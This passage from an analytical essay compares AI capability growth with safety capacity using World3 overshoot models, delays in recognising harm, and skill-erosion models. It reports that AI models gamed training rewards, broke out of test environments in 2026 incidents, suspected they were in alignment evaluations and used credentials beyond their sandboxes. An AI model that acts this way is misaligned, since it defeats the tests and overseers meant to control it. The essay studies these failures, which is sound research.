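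Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers later risks. If the developer shifts computing power from customers to safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent in a pessimistic version of the model and from 25 to 14 percent in a milder one. Both results are within one percentage point of those of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. In this model, safety capacity can grow faster without slowing capability, though a large risk remains.

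| Model | Price of safety | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AI labour | Depends on exponents that remain unmeasured |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Lost consumption | Enough to offset the dangers of new technology, since β is greater than α |
| Jones, 2023 | The benefits of further AI use | Stopping ends the risk; nothing else reduces it |
| Jones, 2025 | A share of GDP | Diminishing returns, with half the baseline risk impossible to remove |
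| Gan | Computing power for customers or capability research | Research builds knowledge that lowers later risks |

The models based on willingness to pay also assume that people still control the spending. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead consider an economy run by advanced AI. They expect such an AI to take the risk of extinction into account. But if its values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was raising the risk, it might underestimate the danger and fail to act.

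### Which kinds of safety society supplies

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks how civilisation can benefit from new technology while supplying enough safety. He agrees with the mathematician John von Neumann that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology creates, but is less confident that they will keep doing so if superintelligent AI creates those problems faster.

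Companies have more reason to fix failures that would drive away customers than to prevent harm to strangers or a rare disaster that would also destroy their competitors. Jones (2025) similarly notes that AI developers' decisions impose risks on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. The economic models assume a single planner who counts everyone's losses, so real spending on safety could stay far below what that planner would choose, even in a very rich society.

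Nielsen is especially worried about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group with ordinary resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks people will probably discover some if research continues under the present institutions of "technocratic capitalism", and that superintelligent AI would speed this up. Customers will pay for an AI that reliably obeys its users, but this kind of safety would be no protection, because some users would ask for the recipe.

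Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on what else exists at the time. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to one that is already immune, and a missile shield is more useful if it is built before the missiles. Safety capacity can therefore keep up with capability on average and still fail if one defence comes too late. Nielsen also suggests some recipes might be almost impossible to defend against in any circumstances. More safety research would do little against those unless it led people to avoid discovering them.

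### Evidence on safety effort

The available data mostly cover inputs such as staff, computing power and money. In 2025, organisations active in the field had about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy and other non-technical questions, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. A curve fitted to the years since 2010 shows technical staff growing by 21 percent a year, which doubles the number every 3.6 years. These are rough estimates that miss many academics and Chinese groups, and the numbers for large companies are partly guesswork. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, concluded from a separate rough estimate that AI's safety specialists "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

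METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, twelve times as fast as the number of technical safety staff. This comparison is partly misleading because it sets an input to safety research against an output of capability research. Human headcount also becomes a worse measure of total effort as AI systems take over more of the work. Computing power may be a better measure. If a developer's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and safety keeps a constant 6 percent of it, the computing power for safety grows just as fast. But EconoTimes reports Anthropic's share for only one week, which isn't enough to tell whether it is rising or falling.

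Publication counts are hard to interpret. The Chinese organisation Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The increase is nearly 60 percent in ten months, but those two months may not be typical, and papers range from breakthroughs to minor variations. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compared the companies using their published research. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that leading developers rarely publish the work that improves their best models. Safety's share of published papers is therefore a poor measure of its share of the research.

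Funding for independent safety work depends heavily on the success of AI companies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of safety funding depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that other major donors also have much of their wealth in AI. Safety budgets may therefore grow with the industry, much like the fixed share in the race model. A crash would cut them, though one of Chen's commenters suggested that this might matter less if AI development slowed too.

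None of these figures measures safety capacity itself. Estimating λₛ and βₛ would take several years of records, on a consistent scale, of the effort put into a safety problem and the resulting progress. Researchers have estimated the equivalent numbers for capability because they can measure how much computing a program needs to reach a given level of performance. Progress on a narrow safety task might be measured in a similar way, for example by counting the training environments a team can properly vet each month. No estimate seems to have been published for oversight as a whole. There is therefore no direct evidence for either the pessimists' assumption that the ceiling must rise too slowly or the optimists' hope that AI labour will lift it in time.

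## Delay in noticing and responding

If people have to slow growth themselves, the outcome depends on how long they take. Harm has to appear, someone has to recognise it and decide what to do, and the decision has to take effect. World3 and AI both have delays at each step, but the longest ones come at different points.

### Where World3's delays come from

Wolfram's *Scenario_1*, the documentation for a computer version of World3, gives the length of each delay. Pollution takes 20 years on average to get from its source to the places where it does damage. In the model's equations, which WorldDynamics lists in full, it passes through three stages that each take a third of that time. Of a tonne released today, about 4 percent arrives within 5 years, 19 percent within 10, 58 percent within 20 and 94 percent within 40. A scientist who looked for damage after five years would find very little,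 and damage would continue for decades after the pollution stopped.

In World3, people take two years to notice a food shortage but 20 to notice a change in life expectancy. Parents have extra children to make up for those who die young, and they keep doing so long after survival improves. The model has no governments, so the closest thing to a collective decision is the size of family that people want, which depends on industrial output per person about 20 years earlier.

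Decisions then take effect slowly, because machines last and people live a long time. Industrial capital lasts 14 years on average, and service capital, such as schools and hospitals, lasts 20. Even if all investment stopped, industrial capital would take almost ten years to fall by half. A young population responds even more slowly, because only people aged 15 to 44 have children in World3 and today's children have yet to reach that age. *Gompertz and Verhulst frameworks for growth and decay description* (2011) points out that in the standard run, delays like these also keep pollution rising after industry has peaked.

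The exact values are uncertain. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted World3 to fit real data, and the lifetime of industrial capital and the pollution delay were among the values that changed most.

### The same steps in AI

Training can also cause harm that appears only later. OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded the use of unintended methods, a habit that may do no damage until a model finds a way out of its test environment. The delay between training and harm can't be longer than the model has existed, so it is probably months at most.

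The delay could be much longer for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) points out that developers of these models can't monitor how people use them or stop misuse. Someone could remove a model's safeguards years after its release. This is the closest AI counterpart to a pollutant that has been released but hasn't yet reached the place where it does harm.

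Even a company that keeps detailed records can take weeks to recognize a problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Anthropic took until September, at least six weeks later, to find similar incidents in its own records and conclude that its models had been reckless.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing model development, four weeks after it disclosed the break-in. The US government responded later, on 29 September, when President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety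 teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The table expresses these periods in doublings of METR's time horizon, at 3.6 months or about 110 days each.

| Step | Delay in World3 | AI case | Length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm appears | 20 years for pollution | Habits from training lead to a break-in | Probably months | Unknown |
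| Someone recognises it | 2 years for food shortages, 20 for life expectancy | OpenAI's disclosure to Anthropic's diagnosis | At least 42 days | 0.4 or more |
| Someone decides | 20 years for family size | OpenAI's disclosure to the accord | 70 days | 0.6 |
| The decision takes effect | 14 years for industrial capital, 20 for service capital | Accord to auditors | 93 days | 0.8 |
| | | Accord to minimum standards | 124 days | 1.1 |

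The accord may not have been a response to the break-in, so the 70 days are only a rough guide to how fast a government can decide. The date for minimum standards is 194 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the time horizon would grow about 3.4-fold in that period. Companies will then need more time to comply, and the standards will do little until they do.

The AI delays are far shorter than World3's in calendar time, but much of the difference disappears when the delays are measured against the speed of growth. World3's 20-year pollution delay is about one doubling of twentieth-century industrial output, and the accord's 124-day delay is slightly more than one doubling of the time horizon.

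AI has much less physical momentum than the population in World3, however. That population can keep growing after birth rates fall, because teenagers already born will go on to have children. Testers and developers can halt tests and training runs once they decide to, as they did in 2026. Except with open-weight models, most of the delay in AI comes from recognising a problem and agreeing on what to do, and people can shorten both.

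### Evidence that comes too late

The UN panel calls the recognition problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they make major decisions, but the evidence lags behind AI development and may come too late for them to act. The UN General Assembly established the panel in 2025, and its 40 members serve independently of governments and companies.

According to the panel, AI capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test, or it may detect that it is being tested. Agents that carry out long tasks with many tools are especially hard to assess. Most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up.

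Tests also become too easy. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI for at least several years. The best score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Once models get nearly everything right, researchers can't use the test to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one, and they have to build a harder test before they can measure further progress.

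The panel faces the same problem. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, at least six months later. At the pace METR found, time horizons more than triple in six months. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs in the meantime.

The report gives the overshoot argument useful but limited support. For capability, it gives a doubling time of four to seven months on certain software tasks, but it has no comparable figure for governance. Its claim that governance lags therefore rests on the broad judgement of a large and varied group of experts. The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and recommends monitoring AI systems after release and collecting reports of incidents, as other high-risk industries do.

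One response is to act before the evidence is complete. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best early, when officials know least. Once the disease has spread too far to contain, closing them costs as much but achieves less. Waiting for better evidence can therefore make strong intervention less worthwhile.

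The comparison is good if AI harms spread quickly through connected systems, as Kolt and colleagues expect. If harms are slow and reversible, waiting for better information makes more sense. World3 models late responses but not repealed ones, and early decisions about AI may not last. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required reports from developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

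### How long an ideal observer would need

Better tests and more staff would shorten the recognition delay but couldn't eliminate it. Li and colleagues calculate how long even an extremely well-informed observer would need to tell a runaway in AI research from steady exponential growth.

In their model, improvements to AI software arrive one at a time, at random intervals, and each multiplies software quality by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays the same if progress is steady, but gets shorter in a runaway because each improvement speeds up research. With Chan and colleagues' central estimates, a 1 percent improvement shortens the average wait by about 0.4 percent.

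The observer sees every improvement as it happens, and knows the initial average wait and exactly how fast the waits would shrink in a runaway. After a preset number of improvements, the observer decides which of the two processes is under way. The chance of a wrong answer must be at most 5 percent in either case.

The results below assume an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months. "Time left" is the average time until the model's growth becomes infinite, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

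| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to an answer | Time left | Growth in software quality by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months (9.4 to 10.8) | 3.6 times |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months (4.4 to 6.9) | 17 times |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months (0.9 to 2.8) | 512 times |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months (0.1 to 0.6) | 100,000 times |

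Small improvements make it easier to tell the two processes apart because there are more of them. A single short wait may be luck, but a gradual shortening over 130 waits probably isn't. The later waits are the most informative because the two processes differ most by then. When improvements are small, the observer needs about 3.2/ℓ^(2/3) of them, where ℓ is the proportional rise in the pace of research after each improvement. If each improvement is one-eighth as large, the observer needs about four times as many, and so can tell the processes apart after about half as much growth on a logarithmic scale.

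Whether the observer's answer comes in time depends on how long the response takes. The accord's 124 days, a little over four months, would usually fit into the time left if improvements were 1 or 10 percent, but not if they were doublings. A longer response would have to start before the observer had an answer. If improvements were doublings, a 12-month response would have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time only if it started while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. In this example, the doubling time is already 4.5 months at the start.

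Li and colleagues say that these numbers are not forecasts. Like the runaway model it builds on, the calculation assumes full automation of AI research. The starting speed and the exponents are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the size of a typical improvement, which nobody knows. A real observer sees papers, product releases and incomplete test results, and doesn't know in advance how strong a runaway would be. If the runaway could be arbitrarily weak, no preset number of improvements would be enough for a reliable test.

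A real observer might also have advantages, since an auditor inside a company could see how much of the research AI was doing instead of inferring it from the timing of improvements. The calculation therefore describes the limit of what someone can learn from the pace of progress alone. It gives some support to the lag premise, because recognition can come too late even when nobody hides anything or ignores the data.

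### Delays that slow growth

A delay in the response makes overshoot worse, but a delay in the growth loop makes it milder. The deployment delay that rules out infinite growth in Li and colleagues' model is an example. Each new system takes a fixed time D to deploy, so the AI workforce at time t is only as good as the software that existed at t − D. Leaving out constants, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = A(t)^(1−β) × A(t − D)^λ

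For the first D months, the workforce depends entirely on existing software, so progress in that period must be finite. The same reasoning applies to every later period of D months, however short the delay or strong the feedback.

A three-month delay, about the length of a large training run, slows growth considerably. In the earlier example, without a delay, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the runaway comes after 19 months. If the delayed version starts at the same speed, with no improvements already waiting for deployment, software quality grows about fourfold in the first 12 months instead of 13-fold. After 18 months it has grown about tenfold, compared with about 1,900-fold without the delay.

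Growth still accelerates. In the long run, the number of completed doublings doubles about every 6.4 months, so a developer that had completed 20 doublings would reach 40 a little over six months later. The theorem also assumes that every improvement takes effect only after deployment. It doesn't cover a system in which some improvements help immediately, such as better instructions for models already in use, or one in which AI keeps shortening the deployment time.

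Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about society as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products that people adopt. Organisations have to change how they work before a new technology has much effect, so institutions have time to adapt. The UN panel lists similar obstacles to adoption, including high initial costs, uncertain returns, resistance to change and difficulty finding a worthwhile use.

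If harm comes mainly from widespread use, the speed of adoption matters more than how fast the best models improve. The panel's figures suggest that adoption can also be fast. The web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. But opening a chatbot takes minutes, while reorganising a hospital around AI takes far longer, so the two kinds of adoption may happen at very different speeds.

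Experiments add another delay. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that no amount of intelligence can remove the time it takes to test ideas in the physical world. Luuk simulated agents that searched for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but each test took just as long. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital one where tests were 100 times faster.

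Intelligence still helped a great deal. An agent that usually chose well finished up to nine times as fast as an ordinary one. That is close to the model's maximum, the ratio of the two agents' intelligence scores (0.9 and 0.1). Those scores are assumptions, so the simulation can't show how much faster a real superintelligence would be. A more intelligent researcher might also design experiments that settle several questions at once. The UN panel reports that automated chemistry laboratories have already sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. Some experiments will always take time, but research could still go faster than it does today.

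### AI companies as their own first users

AI companies avoid much of the delay that slows adoption elsewhere. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without finding customers, retraining another company's staff or waiting for a hospital to approve it. Li and colleagues report that as OpenAI used coding agents more, it ran more experiments and gave the agents more complex tasks. Greater computing power may account for some of the increase, and human guidance remained important.

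Most AI research is also digital, and Luuk accepts that the argument about experiments is weak there, because software tests can run quickly and in parallel. Developers still have to wait for training runs and for enough computing power to try out ideas. But these delays last weeks or months, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption across the economy to take decades.

AI can cause some harm before anyone adopts it. In the break-ins of 2026, the models were still being tested, so slow uptake by businesses would not have protected the companies they attacked. Developers and testers could respond fastest, while governments and the public mostly had to wait for them to disclose what had happened. Slow adoption may therefore give schools and hospitals years to prepare for AI, but it gives outsiders little extra time to respond to events inside AI companies.

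## Whether exceeding the limit weakens safety capacity

A late response does more lasting harm if the limit falls in the meantime, and World3 has several feedback loops that lower its limits. If AI has no similar loops, a society that let capability outgrow safety capacity could still slow down and recover, provided that no single failure was too large to survive.

### How World3 lowers its own limits

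In World3, a hectare of undamaged land grows 600 kilograms of food a year without modern inputs such as fertiliser. Wolfram's *Land fertility*, the documentation for this part of the model, explains that overuse lowers this figure. Pollution causes the damage, and some of that pollution comes from the extra chemicals farmers use per hectare to raise their yields. Damaged land recovers gradually, and faster if farmers spend more on maintaining it.

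Suppose pollution destroys 10 percent of the remaining fertility F each year, while F recovers by (600 − F)/T each year, where T is the recovery time in years. Fertility settles where the yearly damage, 0.1F, equals the yearly recovery. If good maintenance keeps T at 2 years, fertility settles at 500. If neglect lets T rise to 20 years, fertility settles at 200 with the same pollution.

Pollution also slows its own absorption. Wolfram's *Pollution dynamics* gives pollution a half-life of 1.5 years at 1970 levels, and in the model this half-life lengthens as pollution accumulates. If it reached 15 years, the same yearly emissions would eventually lead to ten times as much pollution in the environment.

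Farmland can also disappear altogether. According to Wolfram's *Arable land dynamics*, land normally lasts 1,000 years before it erodes away, so farmers lose a tenth of a percent of it each year. Intensive farming shortens that life, and if it fell to 50 years, they would lose 2 percent a year. Fertility can recover, but nothing in World3 brings back eroded land.

A stressed economy makes all of this worse because it has less to spend on repairs. When food is scarce in the model, people shift some farm investment from maintaining the land to increasing this year's harvest. In OpenModelica's *SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.Scenario 5*, better yields feed more people for a while, but then the land quickly loses its fertility and people spend everything they have on growing more food.

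The damage can continue after growth stops. In one scenario that Meadows and colleagues describe, couples have two children on average and people stop trying to get richer. More than seven billion people live at an adequate standard from 2010 to 2040, but the soil deteriorates throughout, and a long decline follows. Anyone who looks only at living standards has little warning of that decline.

A system that exceeds its limit can oscillate around it instead of collapsing if the environment recovers quickly from the damage, according to Natural Capitalism Solutions' summary of *Beyond the Limits*. For a close AI counterpart to World3's erosion, growth in capability therefore has to cause a loss of safety capacity that persists after growth stops or reverses. Three things that might erode in this way are the ability to test AI models, developers' safety commitments and human skill.

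### Tests that models recognise

People can't control AI systems well without knowing what the systems do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced the institute's report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight could get worse as capability advances. AISI researchers then looked for the same changes in new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

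Worryingly, models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

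The 96 percent figure doesn't show how much weaker test results are as evidence of real behaviour. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or changing its behaviour. The effect also depends on how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it were equally suspicious in both settings, its test results would still be a fair guide. Models do sometimes seem to mistake real situations for tests, as in Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

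Rising capability probably contributes to this problem, because a model that understands its situation better is more likely to notice signs of a test. If so, the ceiling falls as capability rises, and capability reaches it sooner. Suppose capability starts at 25 and the ceiling at 100. If the ceiling is fixed, capability reaches it after two doublings. If each doubling also lowers the ceiling by 20 percent, capability reaches it after about one and a half.

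However, this loss is easier to reverse than soil erosion in World3, where shrinking the economy doesn't bring back the eroded land. A developer that went back to an older model would regain most of its ability to test the model it was using, because the older model doesn't become harder to test when a newer one exists. Researchers may also find better tests for the new model. Test recognition could therefore make overshoot come earlier and go unnoticed for longer, but it wouldn't by itself turn overshoot into collapse.

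UK AISI more directly lost some of its ability to measure AI when it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the July incident. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests in real time and reassessed how it designed them. A capable model caused the loss, but the institute restored that ability within about two months and made its tests safer than before.

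### Safety promises under competition

A developer's promise to stop under certain conditions is also part of safety capacity, because it can shorten the delay between noticing a danger and acting on it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, came close to a rule against overshoot: it committed the company to pause whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

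Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what the company thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also pointed out that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that tests often couldn't settle whether a model was dangerous enough to trigger the strictest requirements. Anthropic said it would instead publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models.

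Critics consider this a serious retreat. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The critics have a strong case, because a promise to pause only if others do gives no protection when others keep going, which is when an industry is most likely to overshoot.

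Rapid growth in capability does make such promises harder to keep. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a developer that pauses for six months while its rivals continue ends up with less than a third of their capability. If it doubled once a year, the developer would still have about 71 percent. But a developer with no rivals, or a group of developers all bound by the same rules, could pause without falling behind, however fast their models had been improving.

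Anthropic's argument about tests suggests a more direct connection. If models become harder to assess as they become more capable, a rule that depends on measuring how dangerous they are becomes harder to apply. Weaker testing then undermines another part of safety capacity, the rules that rely on it, much as hunger in World3 reduces soil maintenance.

Commitments are easier to restore than soil, though. Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 even after dropping the promise, and it has since agreed to outside audits. The lasting damage may be to trust, since rivals and governments have less reason to rely on a company's promise if it dropped an earlier one when that became hard to keep.

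### Skills that people stop using

Human skill is the most plausible counterpart to soil, because people can lose it gradually while everything still appears to work. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) drew on 14 expert interviews and found that human oversight gets worse as AI agents prove useful. Operators check the agents' work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

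Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turn a similar idea into a mathematical model. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In their model, better AI destabilises human skill. The equations are:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and K is the AI's capability on the same scale. D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. In the first equation, people learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do themselves, but they learn slowly when they have very little skill. They forget at a rate β as they delegate. The small number ε allows them to relearn a skill from almost nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (with sensitivity γ) and when others delegate (with social pressure δ).

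When K is below 1, two outcomes are stable. People either keep their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose their skill. A tipping point lies between these outcomes and moves closer to the skilled one as AI improves. If α equals β and γ equals δ, the tipping point is at about 7 percent delegation when K is 0.85 and 2.5 percent when K is 0.95. When K reaches 1, the skilled outcome is no longer stable.

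Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with random variation. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but it settled at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90 and at 0.05 when K was 0.95. Skill fell most steeply near K = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. The threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 when they changed the rates of learning and forgetting, the social pressure and the range of tasks AI could do.

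The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10 percent of their tasks. Because the model has two stable outcomes, the threshold of 0.85 also depends on this starting point. A more skilled population that delegated less could withstand better AI.

To relate K to real AI, Park and colleagues divided models' scores on four professional and academic tests by the scores of human experts. On this measure GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. But an AI that does nearly as well as a doctor on an exam can't necessarily do nearly all of a doctor's work, and Park and colleagues accept that their figures are upper bounds. Comparing K with H also requires a common scale for people and machines, which is as hard to justify here as for the capability-control gap.

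### What the skill data show

The best evidence for the model concerns β, the rate of forgetting, which Park and colleagues estimated from four earlier studies. The last column follows from their rates if people delegate everything.

| Skill | Finding | Estimated β | Time to lose half the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' exam performance | 17% lower than a control group after four sessions with GPT-4 | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
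| Detecting growths in colonoscopies | 21% lower after 12 weeks of AI assistance | 0.02 per week | 35 weeks |
| Spatial memory | About 30% lower after three years of GPS use | 0.01 per month | 6 years |
| Pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% failed basic tasks after long use of autopilot | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

Each rate comes from a single data point, so the equation was bound to fit. The studies also measure different things. The students did worse than classmates who had practised without AI, which may mean that they learned less rather than forgot what they knew. The 30 percent loss of spatial memory is inferred from a correlation between GPS use and decline. For the pilots, Park and colleagues treat a 38 percent failure rate as a 38 percent loss of average skill, which would be wrong if many of those who failed had lost only a little skill. The colonoscopy result is probably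 the closest to AI oversight, because it involves experienced specialists whose job is to spot problems.

Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Across 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, the equation, with three shared parameters, accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in scores. But they measured delegation by internet adoption, and almost all the data come from before the public had chatbots. Much of the fit probably reflects lasting differences between countries, since those that start with high scores tend to keep them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that other causes, including the pandemic and curriculum changes, could have contributed to the decline in scores.

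They also say that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the two most important predictions, a sudden collapse at the threshold and a much slower recovery. No long-term study has tested either prediction.

The paper claims that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but this doesn't follow from its own equation. Its supplement says that getting from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 time units, but solving the equation with the same values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92. The larger number comes from applying the very slow initial rate of learning to the whole period, although learning speeds up as people regain some skill. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 78 units, which matches the equation if people start with a skill of 0.01.

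Skill takes about as long to recover as to lose. If β is 0.05, within the tested range, and people delegate everything, skill falls from 0.8 to 0.01 in 88 time units. If AI then disappears, skill takes 105 units to return to 0.8. People are trapped mainly because they keep delegating while AI is available and better than they are. The loss of skill would still matter in an emergency, when they might need it at once.

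Requiring people to practice without AI reduces the loss of skill but doesn't prevent it. Park and colleagues report that doing 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves 92 percent more skill when K is 0.90, but this only raises skill from 0.16 to 0.31, still well below the starting level of 0.8. With 40 percent practice, skill settles at 0.53. People could also use the time that AI saves to improve at something else. In a version of the model with two skills, this raises overall skill as long as AI is good at only one of them.

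### A loss that is harder to reverse

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, makes stronger assumptions about recovery. The paper is about how well people cope with unfamiliar problems. They maintain this ability by exploring, which includes diagnosing faults, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes. An AI that supplies the answer immediately removes some of that exploration. With one symbol changed, the main example is:

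s = s₀ − ca

dz/dt = ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here a is AI use, s is exploration and z is adaptive capacity, all between 0 and 1. Exploration starts at s₀ and falls by c for each unit of AI use. Exploration builds capacity at a rate that depends on η, and when people don't explore, capacity decays at a rate that depends on ρ.

Capacity can hold steady above zero only if z(1 − z) equals ρ(1 − s)/(ηs). The left-hand side is never more than one quarter, so if exploration falls too far, no such level exists. Battu uses η = 4, ρ = 1, s₀ = 0.85 and c = 0.6, which puts the threshold at s = 0.5, or AI use of about 0.58. The equations give these results:

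| AI use | Exploration | Capacity that people can sustain | Level below which capacity dwindles to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | None | Any level |

Capacity declines gradually to about half, after which its only stable level is zero. The last column shows the capacity needed for recovery at each level of AI use. Suppose heavy AI use has reduced capacity to 0.2. Cutting AI use to 0.5 won't restore it, because recovery at that level requires capacity above 0.29, but cutting AI use to 0.3 will. Stopping AI use completely works as long as capacity is above about 0.05. A response can therefore reverse the loss only if it is early or drastic.

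This trap depends on the z² in the equation, which makes weak capacity disproportionately hard to rebuild. If the exponent were 1, any remaining capacity would grow back once people gave up AI. The learning term in Park and colleagues' model is close to that case, so skill there recovers fairly quickly. Battu justifies the higher exponent by noting that learning often requires mentors, established routines and institutional memory. This assumption is reasonable for an inspection agency that has lost all its senior inspectors, but less so for one person relearning to navigate without GPS.

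The loss of capacity may also be hard to see. In Battu's model, an organisation with low capacity can still perform familiar tasks well, but it struggles to abandon a routine that no longer works. The rate at which it does so is roughly proportional to e^(−b/z), where z is capacity and b is the difficulty of the change. If capacity falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the rate falls to about a third of its earlier value when b is 1, and to about one twenty-eighth when b is 3. An AI safety team could therefore handle known kinds of failure well for years but be slow to respond to a new kind.

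Battu also expects people to use more of this kind of AI than is good for society, because they get the immediate productivity gains while others share the loss of adaptability. But AI can also encourage exploration, for example by suggesting competing explanations and leaving the user to judge them. In that case c is negative and more AI use raises capacity. One study that Park and colleagues cite supports this distinction, since students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no decline.

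Battu's parameters are illustrative and haven't been fitted to data. The paper lists predictions for others to test, including that people's unaided performance may recover more slowly after AI is removed than it fell, and that two groups with the same current AI use will differ if one has relied on it for longer. Battu suggests an experiment in which groups reach the same level of AI use by different routes and then face an unfamiliar problem. If their earlier AI use made no difference, a model of accumulated capacity would be unnecessary.

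### Evidence that safety capacity is growing

Several parts of safety capacity have improved while AI has become more capable. In December 2025 the UK government reported, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

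Newer models also respect boundaries more often. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). If safety capacity always declined as capability grew, we would expect the newer model to do worse.

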